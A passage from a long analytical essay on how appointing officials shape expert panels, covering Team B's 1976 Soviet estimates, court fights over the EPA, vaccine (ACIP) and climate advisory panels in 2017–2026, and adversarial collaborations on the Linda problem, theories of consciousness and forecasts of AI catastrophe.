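Wallop's demand for a test of accuracy was reasonable, and Team B did badly on it. After the Cold War, Garthoff found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look bigger.

| Subject | The objectives team's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
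| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The agencies were wrong to expect a small programme | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Moscow might upgrade it to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold it back | Soviet leaders had just slowed it, and kept it slow for nine years |

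The reviewers' Backfire forecast was about 2.1 times the real number. In proportion, this overestimate was slightly worse than the agencies' 1964 underestimate, when the real number of missile launchers was just under twice the top of their range. The Board had set out to correct that kind of error.

U.S. intelligence agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Team B, led by Richard Pipes, considered this lack of evidence ominous. This reasoning was worse than a bad forecast because it meant that no search result could count as evidence against the threat.

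Garthoff was a State Department official during some of these disputes and the CIA published his work, so he is not neutral. But he also criticises the agencies. Drawing largely on an internal CIA review from 1989, he reports that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was too high. The agencies expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988. They also thought Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year after 1976, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that the true rate was about 2%.

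Team B and the agencies were therefore wrong in the same direction, though Team B's errors were usually larger. The Board's complaint was persuasive because forecasts made in the 1960s had been too low, but by 1976 the agencies had already begun to overestimate. At a joint meeting of the three teams in September, a participant whose name the CIA has removed from the minutes argued that underestimates and overestimates came in cycles. He evidently did not persuade Pipes's team that its own estimates might be too high.

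Soviet intentions are harder to check. Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament rather than threatening war from a position of superiority. That counts against the forecast, but it does not show what earlier leaders wanted in 1976. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that those leaders ever believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, though he concedes that nobody can fully settle the question. He also says that Soviet intelligence went on alert for a surprise American attack in 1981 and stayed on alert for much of the decade. A government confident of its superiority would have had less reason to do that.

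The State Department's dissent may have been the most accurate view in 1976. Its analysts thought the Soviet Union was mainly trying not to fall behind American technology, and doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain large enough to change their behaviour. A team of outsiders chosen to develop this view would have been as one-sided as Pipes's team but closer to the truth. Garthoff similarly writes that the country had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

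A one-sided challenger helps if it pushes against the error the experts are making now, but the appointing authority knows only their past errors. This is the main weakness in Moynihan's defence. Whoever appoints a single challenger also chooses the direction of the challenge, a problem that recurred with the US government's climate panel in 2025.

### Why missiles were easier than intentions

The three teams worked in the same months and on the same terms, and the Board had helped choose all of them. Neutrality does not seem to explain why the two technical teams did better, because the minutes show that they also leaned towards alarm. In September, Herbst reported that his group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate suggested, although the group had no data on the guidance systems of the two most important new missiles. Lerch's team thought that Soviet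 defences could probably stop all but 10–15% of American bombers.

But these disagreements were about quantities. A missile's accuracy is a distance, and Herbst could tell the agencies exactly where he differed from them (the quality of the instruments) and what he did not know. On air defence, Lerch and a colleague discussed Soviet exercises, which analysts could count. The colleague admitted that the exercises put less emphasis on low-flying aircraft than the team would have expected, and Lerch replied that the number of such exercises was rising.

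The two sides had no common ground for settling the argument over Soviet intentions. Both agreed that the Soviet Union was building shelters and planning to evacuate its cities. State Department analysts saw this as a sensible precaution, while Pipes's team saw it as part of a plan to survive and win a nuclear war. More information about the shelters would not have settled the disagreement. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration agree beforehand on what would change their minds, but the two sides had not done this.

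Better data also corrected errors about missile accuracy. Garthoff reports that the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, so a challenge on this point was worth making. Tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, and the agencies raised their accuracy estimates too far. By early 1984 they had lowered them again. The Senate committee had praised the technical teams for a constructive process rather than for correct conclusions, and the objectives team's report overestimated the accuracy of the same missiles.

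The technical teams also had narrower tasks. A group estimating the accuracy of four missiles could not easily turn its report into a history of the CIA's errors. Pipes's team had an open mandate and a subject that bore directly on whether Washington should negotiate with Moscow at all, so its members were free to argue about policy and had a motive to do so. One exercise with three teams cannot show how much each of these differences mattered, and the Senate committee put most of the blame on the choice of members. But a more balanced objectives team would still have lacked an agreed test.

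It is reasonable to ask for a "lawyer's brief" when someone else argues the other side and an impartial judge hears both. The 1976 exercise met neither condition. The agencies' analysts were writing a broad estimate that they had begun before the outsiders arrived, not arguing the opposing case, and the Board that received Team B's report had wanted the challenge from the beginning. Anderson's neglected suggestion of presenting the best case on each side would have provided an opposing advocate and spared the Board from having to guess in which direction the experts were wrong.

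The judge is harder to supply, but one of Team B's own recommendations would have helped. Pipes and his colleagues wanted a new team of outsiders to challenge the estimates every two years or so and report to the president without anyone else revising its text. They also proposed that each major estimate include an annex on how estimates of the same subject from the previous two to ten years had turned out, written by analysts who had not worked on those earlier estimates. They did not propose such an annex for the outsiders' reports. With one, a later president could have compared Team B's forecast of 500 Backfire bombers with the actual figure of 235 before deciding how much weight to give the next challenge.

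## When the appointing official applies the safeguard: EPA, vaccine and climate panels, 2017–2026

Congress tried to limit officials' power over their own advisers with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, four years before the Team B exercise. The act requires most outside panels that advise the US government to meet in public and open their records. It also requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee must do.

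Since 2017, three of President Donald Trump's appointees have removed expert advisers or appointed new ones, and each defended the change as a safeguard. Scott Pruitt at the EPA and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at the health department cited conflicts of interest, while Chris Wright at the Energy Department wanted more balance. Courts ruled against all three, but only after each had received months or years of advice from people he preferred.

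### Why judges avoided the balance rule

*The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters, 2012) reports that Congress passed the Act because it was worried about the growing number of advisory committees, their cost and their bias. By 2007, the government had 915 active committees with about 65,000 members. Courts rarely enforced the Act's requirement that committees be fairly balanced. Two federal appeals courts had ruled that judges could not apply it, and at least two others had ruled that judges could but gave agencies wide discretion.

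A 1989 case about a food safety committee had already shown the problem. The Department of Agriculture had appointed six people from the food industry, six from federal agencies, and six academics, researchers and state officials. The plaintiffs objected that too many members had industry ties and that none was a consumer representative with public health expertise. They lost, and two of the three judges explained why in separate opinions.

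Judge Silberman thought that a court could enforce balance only by sorting points of view into a few categories, as if they were political parties. Even "consumer representative" was a loaded term, he argued, because it usually meant someone who wanted more regulation, although opponents of regulation also believe they are helping consumers. Judge Friedman was more willing to let courts intervene, but his test would rule out little more than committees made up entirely of industry members.

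Silberman's objection is hard to answer. The National Academies and their critics could not agree on whether to balance affiliations or perspectives, and an official can nearly always find some respect in which a slanted panel is balanced. Walters proposed that judges check whether the committee's record covers all the relevant viewpoints instead of counting seats. That test would be easier for a court to apply, but it would also be easier to satisfy, since an organiser could put a critic's paper in the record and then ignore it.

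### The EPA bars its own grant holders

On 31 October 2017, Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. In Physicians for Social Responsibility's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Injunctive Relief, and Vacatur* (2018), a group of scientists and health organisations asked a court to strike down the ban.

Pruitt said the ban would make advisers more independent. A scientist who needs the agency's money may indeed hesitate to contradict it, but federal ethics rules already addressed this problem. According to the legal research site Midpage (2020), grant holders could serve as long as they stayed out of matters that would specially affect their own grants. Pruitt replaced this case-by-case rule with a one-page directive that covered about 22 scientific committees.

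The directive applied only to members from outside government who currently held a grant. It added no limit on people who took money from companies the EPA regulates. Courthouse News reports that Johnston, a scientist, lost his seat on the Science Advisory Board after he refused to give up grant-funded research on water quality. A critic quoted there complained that grant holders' replacements often lacked the same scientific credentials.

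The ban probably deprived the committees of expertise. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises briefs arguing that EPA grants are so competitive that the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. The agency also funds work on newly recognised environmental questions, on which there may be few other specialists. The FDA faces the same difficulty with rare diseases, but it can waive a conflict of interest when it needs the expert.

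According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, Pruitt wanted to remove what he and others saw as a bias towards regulation. If so, he was using a remedy for conflicts of interest to correct bias, and only bias in one direction.

A rule that bars EPA grant holders from a panel can change the panel's outlook even if the official never picks a member. In an invented example, 40% of the qualified scientists in a large field hold EPA grants. Three quarters of them favour stricter pollution limits, compared with a third of the other scientists. Half of the field then favours stricter limits, and a panel of 15 drawn by lot has a 50% chance of a majority in favour. If the official bars the grant holders, only a third of the remaining scientists favour stricter limits, and the chance of a majority in favour falls to about 9%.

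The ban led to three lawsuits. The EPA initially won two of them because trial judges in Washington and Massachusetts held that they had no power to review the directive, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A New York court ruled against the agency in February 2020. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* reports that on 15 April the court struck down the ban and refused to let the EPA keep it in place while looking for a better justification.

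Later that month, a federal appeals court in Washington revived the case that the EPA had won in a lower court there. According to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the judges found a usable legal standard in the government's own regulations on advisory committees and did not have to decide what a balanced committee looks like. Judge Tatel wrote that the EPA had failed to consider how the ban would affect its legal duties to use science. The judges were unanimous, and one of them had been appointed by Ronald Reagan, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*.

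The scientists' victory did little to change the existing committees. The New York ruling stopped the EPA from using the policy to exclude grant holders in future, but did not require it to reopen any committee's membership, so anyone Pruitt's policy had helped onto a panel during the previous 29 months could stay. Because the Washington judges had objected to the lack of explanation, a later administrator could try the same ban again with a fuller explanation.

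### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. Federal judge Brian Murphy noted in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that insurers must by law cover the vaccines ACIP recommends at no cost to patients. The committee's advice also affects veterans' and Medicaid benefits and the vaccines the government buys for poorer children.

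On 9 June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He said that he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines and that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, published in the newsletter tdefender, gives his reason as the members' "financial ties to Big Pharma". The newsletter sides with Kennedy, and its publisher, Children's Health Defense, tried to join the lawsuit that followed.

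Genevieve Kanter, who had studied conflicts and votes on the FDA's committees, found with colleagues in JAMA that summer that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. Members don't declare every conflict, so the true figure may have been higher. At the 2024 rate, a committee of 17 would have about one member with a conflict, and the chair could ask that member to sit out a vote. Kennedy instead dismissed the whole committee, including members who had reported no conflicts.

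Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later. Murphy found that choosing new members had normally taken about two years. The CDC would invite names from medical organisations, universities and past members, and a steering committee would examine each candidate's CV, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. Kennedy named the first group less than four months after taking office, so he could not have followed that process even if he had started looking on his first day.

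Kennedy also removed representatives of medical associations from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, saying they were "special interest groups". He had already objected to outside interests among the voting members, and now applied the same objection to people who had no vote but knew the studies.

Many of the new members had criticised vaccines, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026). Murphy's ruling covers three of their decisions:

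| Meeting | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain the preservative thimerosal |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccination should depend on an individual decision with a doctor or other provider, instead of being routine |
| December 2025 | Parents should decide individually whether newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine, if the mother tests negative |

The December vote was 8 to 3, so the new members did not always agree. In January 2026, the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, on the advice of the heads of three other agencies and after an instruction from Trump. The health department bypassed its own new committee, ACIP, for most of those changes.

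### How a judge enforced balance

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in July 2025 over COVID vaccines. In November, they added a challenge to the committee's membership. The government argued that the health secretary's discretion over vaccine advice was so wide that no court could review it. Murphy asked whether that would still be true if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said it would.

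Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that the medical groups were likely to win. He relied on a 2020 decision in one of the EPA cases, in which an appeals court had read the Act as a guard against "inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest". The litigation over Pruitt's ban, which had done little for the EPA's committees, therefore made Kennedy's easier to challenge.

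Murphy largely avoided Silberman's problem by examining the members' expertise before their views. ACIP's charter requires expertise in immunisation, in the use of vaccines or in research on them. Murphy reviewed the appointments of 13 members and found no evidence of relevant vaccine experience for six, and too little for three more. Those three included Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management with two papers on vaccines, and Robert Malone, who had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s. Murphy reasoned that a committee of non-experts cannot represent the range of views among experts. He also treated the hurried selection as evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance.

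Levi told The Defender that he was puzzled that a judge felt able to assess the members' qualifications. Murphy had already conceded that the members might have relevant experience he had not seen, but the government had given him little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

The greater weakness of Murphy's approach is that a more careful official could evade it. Had Kennedy chosen 13 accomplished vaccine researchers who all shared his doubts, the charter's requirements would have given Murphy much less basis for ruling against him. Murphy would have had to decide how many supporters and critics of routine vaccination make a fair committee, the question Silberman thought judges could not answer. The medical groups had also accused Kennedy of undue influence, but Murphy did not need to rule on that.

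He based part of his standard on documents that the government can rewrite, namely the charter and a "membership balance plan" in which the department had described the expertise the committee needed. Federal regulations required such plans when Kennedy began replacing members, but the government dropped the requirement in December 2025. Critics have since warned that a new charter could help Kennedy restrict access to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

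Murphy suspended the 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January cut in routine vaccines until a final judgment. The government had asked him to suspend only as many members as balance required. He refused because he would in effect have been choosing the committee himself, by veto. As a result, he also suspended four members whose expertise he had not faulted. He did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

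### A committee that cannot meet

ACIP has not met since December 2025. The government accepted the suspension of the votes and of the January changes, and appealed only over the appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the government's lawyers complained in June that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

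At a hearing in Boston on 6 October, Zorn said that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while the courts might block any new members too, as Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports. Zorn's claim seems overstated, because Murphy had expressly declined to assume that the department could not appoint a lawful committee, and nothing in his order prevented it from running a proper search.

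The appeals judges had their own doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why Murphy had the legal power to block the appointees, or what harm he meant to prevent. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also describes a judge who could not tell what authority the order was based on. The appeals court could therefore lift the suspension without deciding that Kennedy's committee was balanced.

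Jaxen, a blogger who opposes the suspension, reported in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the appeal was still pending in mid-November and that the committee's next meeting was due on 24–26 February 2027. On 30 October, the health department had asked for nominations by 31 December. Demasi points out in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the notice left open whether the department would replace the whole committee or fill only some seats.

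The delay is already costing patients money. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a flu vaccine that the FDA had approved in August 2026. His insurer said it did not cover the vaccine because ACIP had not recommended it. For calendar-year insurance plans, a recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage compulsory from January 2028, but one in January 2027 would delay that until January 2029. Insurers can choose to pay sooner, and COVID vaccines follow a faster timetable.

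The ruling has undone the new committee's votes, but it has not fully restored the position before June 2025. Without a working committee, newly approved vaccines lack the recommendation that would oblige insurers to pay for them. A long deadlock could therefore suit someone who wanted fewer new vaccines in routine use.

### Five authors on the climate

Wright formed a new panel instead of dismissing an existing committee. In 2025, he chose five scientists known for questioning mainstream assessments of climate change and asked them to write a new assessment. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, his purpose was to "provide clarity and balance". The five scientists, called the Climate Working Group, met in private and published their report in July.

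The report mattered because the EPA was trying to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. More than 85 scientists published a joint review accusing the group of bias and many errors. In September, the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened.

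The five authors defended their report by saying that they had worked without editorial control from the department and that official assessments had neglected the evidence they discussed. Both points could be true even if the group was unbalanced. As with Team B, the choice of members made the conclusion predictable, and an official who already knows what the members have argued for years has no need to edit their report.

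Wright could have made a better case for balance by adding the five to a larger committee, where other specialists could have challenged their drafts. A report by dissenters alone would balance the official assessments only if readers gave both equal weight. That would be the same false balance that an evenly split panel can create, but produced by a separate report instead of extra seats.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Act. In January 2026, the court ordered the government to hand over some of the records it was withholding and to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report. In its judgment on 30 January, the court declared that the group had not been exempt from the Act, but accepted that the government had made up for the secrecy by disclosing its records. It also dismissed the EPA from the case because it found no persuasive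 evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act.

None of this led to the report's withdrawal or stopped officials from citing it. But when the EPA repealed its 2009 finding in February, it relied mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act rather than the group's account of the science. The National Academies and the 85 scientists may have made the report harder to use, but an agency that can reach its goal through a legal argument may not need a scientific panel.

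Secrecy was easier for the court to deal with than balance would have been, because a judge can establish whether a group met in public without deciding what range of scientific opinion is balanced. But publishing the records afterwards could not give critics the chance to take part while the group was still writing.

### How a safeguard becomes a reason to replace a panel

A conflict-of-interest rule can show who should not judge a question, and a call for dissent can show which view a panel lacks, but someone still has to choose the new members. If that person is an official who wants a different verdict, they can use a real fault in the old panel to justify appointing a new one with a worse fault.

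Such faults are easy to find, because most experts have taken someone's money or defended some position. Outsiders with a stake in the outcome can exploit this too. In 2010, Walters recounts, the owner of the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA objected to four voting members of a new FDA committee on tobacco. They had testified against tobacco companies and advised drug companies that sell products to help people stop smoking. The company had its own reasons for wanting them gone, although their ties were substantial and a consistent rule might well have excluded them.

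The replacements are therefore better evidence of the official's motive than the complaint is. An official who wanted to reduce conflicts would presumably remove the members who had them, keep the others, and examine the newcomers at least as strictly. Pruitt's rule applied to money from the EPA but placed no new limit on money from industry. Kennedy dismissed members whether or not they had conflicts, and nine of the 13 replacements whom Murphy reviewed lacked the expertise the charter requires.

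Kennedy's supporters would reply that voters elected an administration that promised change. Malone argues in *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* that the ruling let a judge and an entrenched bureaucracy block reforms the administration had a mandate to make. As one of the suspended members, he has an interest in the outcome, but his argument deserves an answer because a government that could never change its advisers would be stuck with their mistakes.

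A government can disagree with a panel without replacing its members. When the National Cancer Institute's director rejected the NIH panel's conclusion about mammograms in 1997, the panel's reasoning remained public and anyone could compare it with his. Replacing the members hides the disagreement, because the official can then present his own preference as the committee's advice. ACIP's endorsement also carried legal weight, since Congress had tied insurance coverage to its recommendations.

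These cases count as capture only if the officials had a stake in the answer. A politician who has promised supporters a particular result has one, even if he would gain no money from it. The courts decided whether the officials had explained themselves, followed the right procedure and appointed people with relevant knowledge, but never ruled on the officials' motives.

A limit on the pace of replacement would have protected the committee without requiring anyone to prove a motive. If Kennedy had been allowed to fill at most four of the 17 seats a year, and to remove other members only for a conflict of interest he had publicly identified, he could not have appointed a majority of nine until the third year. He could still have left seats empty or ignored the committee's advice, but the public would have seen him do it.

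### What the courts could undo

The three cases ended in quite different remedies:

| | EPA grant holders | Vaccine committee | Climate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's action | Ban, October 2017 | Dismissals, June 2025 | Report, July 2025 |
| Main ruling | April 2020 | March 2026 | January 2026 |
| Time between them | 29 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Remedy | Court struck down the ban | Court suspended 13 appointments and the committee's votes | Court declared that the Act applied, and the government disclosed records |
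| What remained | The committees' existing members | The 17 dismissals | The report |

Murphy's order had the largest practical effect. He could issue it fairly quickly because the medical groups had asked for temporary relief, which required them to show that they would probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The harm he accepted was mostly the cost of unpaid work that the new vaccine schedule created for doctors and their associations, who could not recover the money from the government. He called this a close question, and another judge could have ruled the other way and let the committee continue until trial.

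The votes were also unusually easy to undo because they had legal force, and suspending them removed it. A court has less to suspend in a scientific report. Murphy mentions a remedy that would suit a report better, an injunction forbidding an agency to rely on a committee's work. An earlier court had considered such an injunction the only way to achieve the Act's purpose. An injunction could have kept the climate group's report out of later decisions, but the January judgment in that case did not include one.

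The remedy in the EPA case may become harder to obtain. The New York court struck down Pruitt's ban for everyone, including scientists who had not sued. WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, in a case about medical bills, the government asked the Supreme Court to end or limit courts' power to do this. If the government wins, a scientist excluded by a similar ban may have to bring her own case. Malone similarly complains that Murphy's suspensions are a way round the Supreme Court's 2025 limits on nationwide injunctions.

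The Act also may not protect the committees with the most power. Two weeks before his ruling, Murphy asked both sides in a *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026) whether it applied to ACIP. The Supreme Court had remarked in 2025 that a similar health panel "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. Both sides agreed that the Act covered ACIP, so he did not have to settle the point. If a later court took the remark literally, a panel could lose its legal right to balanced membership once its recommendations became binding, unless the law that gave it that power also set rules for choosing its members.

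## Adversarial collaboration: consciousness science and forecasts of AI risk

Kennedy and Wright could steer a panel's advice because they chose everyone on it. An adversarial collaboration leaves fewer choices to an official, because the researchers on opposing sides design the test themselves. Psychologists developed the method as an alternative to exchanging hostile papers. Researchers have since tried it on two larger disputes, over how the brain produces consciousness and over whether AI will destroy humanity.

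### How the method works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried adversarial collaboration on their own dispute about the "Linda problem", then set out a procedure for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Linda is a single, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable for her than "bank teller". That ranking can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

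Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked for a number ("Of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers?") and worded the question more clearly, since some readers take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together. Mellers acted as arbiter. Their advice to others comes down to six steps:

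1. The opponents agree on a first study and, if their differences are deep, choose an arbiter whom both trust.
2. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can remember it differently later.
3. The arbiter settles disagreements along the way and controls the data.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will not settle the matter, and each side may propose one more experiment.
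5. All of them sign a joint article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. They work to agreed deadlines. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

Hertwig predicted the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not. Separate groups of students each estimated one of the quantities below, out of 100 people like Linda.

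| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one other occupation to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig, with nothing else to estimate | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman, with five other groups to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The clearer wording made no difference in the first experiment and little in the third, as Kahneman had expected. In the second it removed the error, which he had not expected. Each man's follow-up supported his view, so a procedure that allowed only one follow-up would have favoured whoever designed it. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the stereotype, but they had not agreed on an explanation when they signed the article.

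Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who also disagreed with each other, had already used much the same method with Edwin Locke's help. The Linda dispute also continued after the collaboration. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* repeated the experiment with 1,032 people.

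### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two leading theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. Under integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. Proponents of IIT expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the cortex. Under global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely in a burst called ignition, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part.

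Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, representing IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene, representing workspace theory, helped design the test and signed the results. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

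The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes appear for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while looking out for rare targets. The researchers recorded 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which follows activity from moment to moment. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For the two scanning methods, the researchers tuned their analysis on a third of the data and ran the real test on the rest.

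Both sides had registered three predictions, with criteria for passing and failing.

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | At the back of the cortex, and adding prefrontal data should not help. **Held.** | In the prefrontal cortex. **Held in part:** it showed whether the image was a face or an object, but hardly ever which way it was facing. |
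| What happens while an image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. **Held,** though information about the direction a face was pointing faded after half a second. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it vanishes. **Failed:** none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts as predicted. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. **Failed:** they synchronised only briefly. | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly. **Failed** on the registered measure, though an exploratory one found it. |

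IIT has more successes in the table than its rival, but the first is little evidence for the theory, because the two sides had agreed beforehand that the prediction was not critical for IIT, and other theories make it too. IIT's failed prediction about synchronisation bears on one of its main claims, that a network's connections help to determine what a person experiences.

Both sides could partly explain their failures. IIT's proponents could point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the synchronisation should have appeared, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also read the results as support for their broader view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. Workspace theorists suggested that participants may hardly have noticed an image disappearing, since their task did not depend on it. Ferrante and colleagues found the workspace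 theory's failure hard to explain away, because the same prefrontal areas had responded strongly when the image appeared and other parts of the brain responded when it vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace proponents have since published their own interpretation of the data.

The consortium declined to name a winner, writing that "scientific progress is rarely a matter of simple verdicts". The two sides had agreed what each result would mean, and that some results mattered more than others, but they had no formula for combining them. Ferrante and colleagues call for one. A panel that has to answer yes or no would need the formula before the experiment began, because afterwards each side would know which weights favored its theory.

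Neither side has abandoned its theory, but they have agreed to further tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

### Was one of the theories science at all?

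The consortium first presented results at a conference in June 2023. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated IIT as a leading and well-tested theory, and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's core ideas. Some signatories supported rival theories. The critics restated their case in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, and IIT's defenders replied there.

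Ferrante and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They could not easily test IIT's core mathematics, so they tested where in the brain its proponents expect consciousness to arise. A proponent could respond to a bad result by giving up the predicted location and keeping the mathematics. But Ferrante and colleagues concede the same about workspace theory, so the concession alone cannot show that only IIT is unscientific.

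The quarrel shows a problem for any official body that uses the method. A joint test, like an evenly split panel, gives two views equal standing, and people who think one of them deserves no hearing have no say. The consortium chose these theories because a literature review had shown that both were prominent. An appointing authority with an interest in the outcome could choose less defensibly, perhaps by matching a mainstream view against a fringe one or by leaving out the critics it found most awkward. The people it left out would not have agreed to the test and would have no reason to accept the result.

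### Forecasting an AI catastrophe

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked people who disagreed about it to look for nearer events that would change their minds. The project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk.

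The sceptics came from a tournament the institute held in 2022, where they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which was funding the project, and then through a wider search. It expected each to put the risk above 10%.

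Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for questions that might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

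| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had responded more to AI since GPT-4's release that March. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups. In a closing survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, although some participants still felt misunderstood.

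### What would close the gap?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for revealing questions and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to measure how much a person could expect to learn from the answer.

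To see how this works, take someone who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that it would lower the risk to 6.2%. If it does not happen, she would raise her estimate to 29.7%. The two cases average out to her present view:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

By the institute's measure, the answer would be worth roughly 5% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The best question was worth about that much to the median concerned participant and nearly 10% to the median sceptic.

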